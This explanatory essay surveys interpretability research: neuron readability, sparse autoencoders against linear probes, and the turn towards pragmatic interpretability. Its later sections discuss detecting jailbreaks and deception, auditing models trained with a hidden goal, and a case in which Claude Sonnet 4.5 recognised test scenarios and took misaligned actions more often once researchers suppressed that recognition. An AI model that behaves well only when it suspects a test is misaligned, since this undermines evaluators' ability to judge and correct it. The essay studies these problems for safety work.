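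In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field went wrong at the first step, when it gave up on neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the view he now rejects. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah assumed that later neurons would read the car back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he never saw a second example.

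According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he also now thinks that the most famous polysemantic neuron, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, detected a V shape common to both. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture, he found that 99% to 100% of them were. Neurons in smaller versions did not combine unrelated concepts either, but covered broader ones, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car.

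For language models, his main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", because neurons in recent models can be strongly active in either direction. He estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Counting this way somewhat favours his conclusion, because a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one on each side, counts as two clean poles.

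Cammarata explains most of the remaining oddities by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows new branches from its original concept during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history is plausible, and Cammarata says he has seen neurons grow this way throughout training. But a researcher looking for a chain of associations can often find one between two barely related things. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on the definition of "one thing" and on how many weak activations the auditor includes.

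His colleagues followed with a more demanding test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They had AI agents study neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe them in words, then checked what the descriptions could predict. A second model could use them to tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is usually easy to reject. More convincingly, when the researchers disabled a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitute could have repaired. The figure covers strong activations, which seem to matter most, since removing the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

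*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studies neurons by their effect on the output instead of by what activates them. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a shared running total, the residual stream. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed direction to that total. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, so its effect is the same even though its inputs make it look polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

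Their work also bears on Nanda's project on factual recall, whose failure he had blamed on superposition. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons as detectors and for steering, with some success.

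Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has about 459,000 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers), and each adds its own direction to a stream with only 4,096 dimensions, so these directions cannot all be perpendicular. Anthropic trained its Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs on the residual stream, so they address a problem that would remain even if Cammarata is right that neurons are readable. His evidence is a bigger problem for SAEs trained on MLP neurons. According to the summary in Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, Cammarata found that SAEs mostly rediscovered neurons that already existed.

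Nanda called Cammarata's work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports Nanda's objection that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Cammarata agrees that he has not offered a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

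Nanda's caution is most justified for those combinations. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire experiment. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A researcher with an accurate description of each of those neurons would still have to work out how they combine to produce a single token.

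## What later tests found, and how Nanda changed his approach

In Vienna, Nanda listed the work still needed on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). He wanted to know whether they helped with real problems, such as hallucinations, debugging and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). He also wanted better evaluations and for people to try to break SAEs before the field relied on them too heavily. His own team did much of this work over the following year, and the results changed his mind about SAEs.

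### Detecting harmful intent

SAEs are hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. In March 2025, a DeepMind group that included Smith, Rajamanoharan and Nanda reported a test that avoided this problem. The task was to detect whether a user wanted something harmful, even if a jailbreak disguised the request. Anyone could describe this task without mentioning interpretability, and SAEs that had found the right concepts in Gemma 2 9B ought to help with it.

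The baseline, meaning the simpler method that SAEs had to beat, was a *linear probe*. This is a classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to detect one chosen concept. From an activation x with n entries, it computes the score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and predicts "harmful" if the score is high enough. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. A *sparse probe* works in the same way but uses a few SAE latents instead of the whole activation.

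The researchers thought sparse probes might do better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, though they did not expect this on familiar ones. A linear probe can pick up any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless training examples, while a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to do so.

They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 out-of-distribution examples, which came from other datasets and used other jailbreaks. Some test examples were deliberately misleading, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters, which counted as harmless.

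The researchers measured how often a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance level. The linear probe reached 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution examples. Single latents couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents could, and they also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution examples. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The SAEs had seen no real conversations during training, so the researchers fine-tuned them on chat data, which closed only about half the gap.

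Part of the explanation is that SAEs lose relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, the probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The rest is unclear. Gemma may not represent "harmful intent" as a combination of a few simple concepts, or it may, but the SAE didn't learn them.

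The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because they had helped clean the data used to train the linear probe that beat them. In an early version, one of the SAE latents that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed such differences before training the final probes. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned them too.

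Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did. A probe therefore seems a better way than an SAE to build the deception detector Nanda had hoped for in Vienna, as long as researchers have labelled examples of deception to train it on. They may not have such examples for a model that hides its deception well.

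### More datasets, and an artificial test

One task might have suited SAEs badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which Nanda co-authored, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried 113 datasets, with questions ranging from whether a headline had made the front page to whether one sentence implied another. They tested whether a researcher who picks whichever of five standard methods does best on a validation set would get better results with SAE probes as an extra option. The SAE probe did best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding it as an option slightly lowered average performance on the final test, since the method that looks best in validation isn't always the best.

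Kantamneni and colleagues then tested SAE probes on poor data, where SAEs might have an advantage. They used very few examples, very unequal classes or wrong labels, and found no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, SAE probes often generalised worse than the baseline. These findings make it difficult to attribute the DeepMind result to the choice of harmful intent as the test case.

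*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, tested SAEs more directly. It used artificial data built from chosen features, so the researchers could check which ones an SAE recovered. Three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of the true features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. An SAE can therefore reconstruct most of its input using mostly the wrong features. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than the artificial ones, so the 7–9% is not an estimate for language models.

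The second half of the paper concerns language models, and its results are at least as awkward for SAEs. The researchers held either the directions or the activity patterns of some SAEs at random values. Two years after the Vienna talk, several of the usual evaluations still gave these partly random SAEs about the same scores as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing a model's behaviour.

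### The debiasing experiment

In Vienna, Nanda had described one application of SAEs as "just super cool". In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. They tested it on equal numbers of men and women from each profession.

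The researchers identified 67 latents that contributed to the classifier's decisions in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They looked at the text that activated each latent, judged 55 of the latents irrelevant to a person's profession, and switched those off. When they retrained the classifier on the same biased data, its accuracy rose from 62% to 93%, as high as training on balanced data would achieve. Switching off 55 random latents had essentially no effect.

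The experiment was a small version of a safety problem. If people reward a model for answers they approve of, the training data may not distinguish a model that reports its own beliefs from one that reports its overseers' beliefs. Developers would want to remove the mechanism for reporting overseers' beliefs without having any examples where the two mechanisms would give different answers.

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reports a much simpler solution, which was to delete pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and train an ordinary linear probe on the remaining text.

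| Classifier (Pythia-70M) | Accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased data | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Irrelevant latents off, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Gendered words deleted | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The "worst group" is the one of the four gender and profession combinations on which the classifier does worst. The word-deletion result comes from an earlier layer of the model than the other results; at the original layer, word deletion gave 86.5% accuracy. According to the same post, most of the benefit in the original experiment came from ten latents at the very start of the network, where the network has barely done more than look up the words, so the SAEs may have done little more than find gendered words.

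Marks accepted that this made him less confident the method would work on harder problems. But he maintained that its main attraction was removing a known bias without any labels for gender, which almost no other technique can do. Deleting words doesn't require labels either, but it requires the unwanted concept to be present in a short list of words, unlike "what my overseer believes". It therefore remains plausible that the method would work on such problems, though the biographies don't provide much evidence for this.

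### How much the failures count against SAEs

Marks also disagreed with the conclusion the DeepMind team drew from its probes. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, a classifier that used only a few of them might not generalise better than one that used everything. In his view, the experiment tested an idea about classifiers and showed little about how good the decomposition was. He added that when a simple baseline wins, people should often lower their opinion of interpretability as a whole, because a linear probe used only as a classifier doesn't explain anything.

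Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that "harmful intent" was the researchers' concept, while a good SAE should find the model's own concept, which might be subtly different. It would be more damning if SAEs failed to predict the model's behavior, such as whether it would refuse a request.

Nanda replied that he had changed his mind because of several findings, not just one experiment. SAEs had failed on several practical tasks, including attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge. Researchers had also found many faults in them, such as missing features and latents that stayed inactive when their concept was present. The few successes seemed contrived to him or were cases of discovery. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find uses for them. He also considered how far SAEs had fallen behind, since he would have been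 content with a close second.

Marks seems right about the probing experiment taken alone, and Smith and colleagues had become less sure that even an ideal SAE should perform best in it. Nanda's argument from the whole record of SAEs is harder to answer, though most of the tasks involved detecting or changing a concept that researchers had picked in advance. SAEs have a better record when researchers don't know what to look for.

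### Where sparse autoencoders helped

Nanda, Engels and colleagues credit SAEs with some real discoveries. For example, language models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and they sometimes plan ahead without saying so. SAEs also helped find faults in datasets, as with the question marks. In one grammar dataset, a single latent classified sentences about as accurately as the official labels, because so many of the labels were wrong. However, Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar faults by looking at the texts that scored highest on an ordinary linear probe.

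The example closest to Nanda's safety argument is an audit of a model with a hidden goal. Marks and others trained the goal into the model, and researchers who did not know the goal tried to find it. SAEs helped them extract it. But Marks later noted that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning and needs no access to a model's internals, also worked well. Searching the training data had revealed more than he expected.

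Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar exercise in 2026 with their method for describing activations in ordinary words. AI agents that used the method did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. They could succeed without seeing the model's training data, which an outside auditor may not have. But in both exercises, someone had planted the flaw on purpose. A goal that emerged by accident might be less distinct, and investigators would not know whether there was one to find.

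### The strategy of December 2025

By July 2025, Nanda was telling the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes". In December he returned to FAR.AI's workshop series to explain how his team now worked. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, said that he had not learned much in the first half of 2024, just before the Vienna talk, when the team was mostly trying to improve how well SAEs rebuilt activations.

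Under the new strategy, researchers start with a goal that would matter for the safety of AGI, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests. They can't study future models, so they choose a *proxy task*, which they can measure on a current model and where progress would convince them they were getting closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop complicated ones only if those fail. A partial understanding is enough if it solves the task. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to stop after about two weeks and look for a task that would confirm what they have found.

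Nanda, Engels and colleagues acknowledge that proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a test made of such cases but would miss strategic deception.

Their main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, who summarises Anthropic's report on the model, Sonnet took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it. But it said that it suspected a test in more than 80% of them. Anthropic's researchers therefore looked for directions in its activations that might carry this suspicion. Some came simply from the difference between two prompts, one introducing a fictional scenario and the other a real one:

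v = x(fictional) − x(real).

They then subtracted a multiple of v from Sonnet's activations while it worked through the scenarios. Sonnet mentioned tests less often, and its rate of misaligned actions rose to 8–9% with some directions. Random directions had neither effect. Despite years of investment, SAEs did no better than this subtraction.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues give the rate as roughly 8% and write that Sonnet had been deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass. Henry's summary supports a milder reading. Most settings gave rates between 0% and 5%, and the worst was no higher than the previous model's rate of about 11%. Anthropic thought recognising a test had mostly reminded Sonnet of its principles, and did not take this as a sign of scheming. Subtracting v may also have changed more than Sonnet's awareness of being tested, a problem that Nanda and his co-authors consider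 central to this kind of work.

Even on the milder reading, the case is good evidence for the argument from measurement that Nanda made in Vienna. Sonnet scored zero on the behavioural tests partly because it recognised them as tests, and researchers could show this only by changing something inside the network. They did not need to understand how Sonnet recognises tests, but they could not establish why recognising one made it behave better.

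### Guarantees and the case for full understanding

Nanda's view of safety guarantees changed less than his view of SAEs, since he was already sceptical of such guarantees in Vienna. In the 2025 interview, he said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and that he saw no realistic way to understand enough of the mess inside one to give robust guarantees. Wiblin, the interviewer, summarised the more modest hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other methods to fill the gaps. That would be very useful for monitoring, unless the concepts that matter most for safety tend to be among those missed.

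Others think the field gave up on full understanding too early. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, compares full understanding to using a proper debugger on a faulty program. A debugger often shows programmers that several of their assumptions were false, whereas without one they have to print out a few values at a time and guess what went wrong. Gao argues that full understanding matters most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, as they do if a model might be scheming. The question Anthropic couldn't settle about Sonnet's motives is a fairly good example.

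His other argument is that developers who know why a safety technique works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working on future models. A vector that suppresses a model's suspicion of tests for unknown reasons could stop working without warning, and the next model may need a different one.

Gao also argues that ambitious work does provide feedback, because researchers can test their explanations by using them to simulate activations, as Goodfire's team later did for single neurons. Gao wrote at the end of 2025 that every existing technique scored exactly zero on the strictest tests, so there was plenty of room to measure progress. Gao's own team has trained language models in which most connections are absent. The team can explain some of these models' behaviours with about six neurons and attention channels, whereas each attention head in the circuit behind the sentence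 about Mary and John has 64 channels. But these are new models built to be readable, and Gao can only guess that the approach will extend to existing ones.

A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that full understanding is a coherent aim. The commenter argued that a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and that being certain of the answer to one question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If Gao would settle for more reliable answers, the commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious instead of pragmatic.

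A different criticism of the new strategy comes from *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, which argues that if researchers judge every project against baselines that ignore a model's internals, the projects that survive will be the ones that beat the baseline, whether or not they produced any understanding. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* adds that ambitious work could at least in principle assure people that an AI is reporting its beliefs honestly, while pragmatic work seems only to strengthen existing safety plans. Nanda would probably accept the second point, since in Vienna he had described interpretability as an aid to other work. The first is more serious, because nobody could have said in advance which baseline the addition network would help to beat, and his team's two-week limit would make a project like that hard to pursue.

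DeepMind's team does not want all ambitious work to stop, and calls it one bet among several. But by December 2026, Anthropic had moved in the same direction. Lindsey writes that his team had long aimed mainly to understand neural networks' mechanisms fully by breaking the networks into interpretable parts and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, the team had turned towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

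The two teams explain their decisions differently. Nanda and his colleagues stress that ambitious work had made disappointing progress, while Lindsey puts more weight on the demand created by misbehaving models and silent reasoning. That demand is a reason to use the available tools now, but it doesn't show whether Gao's approach would work if enough people pursued it.
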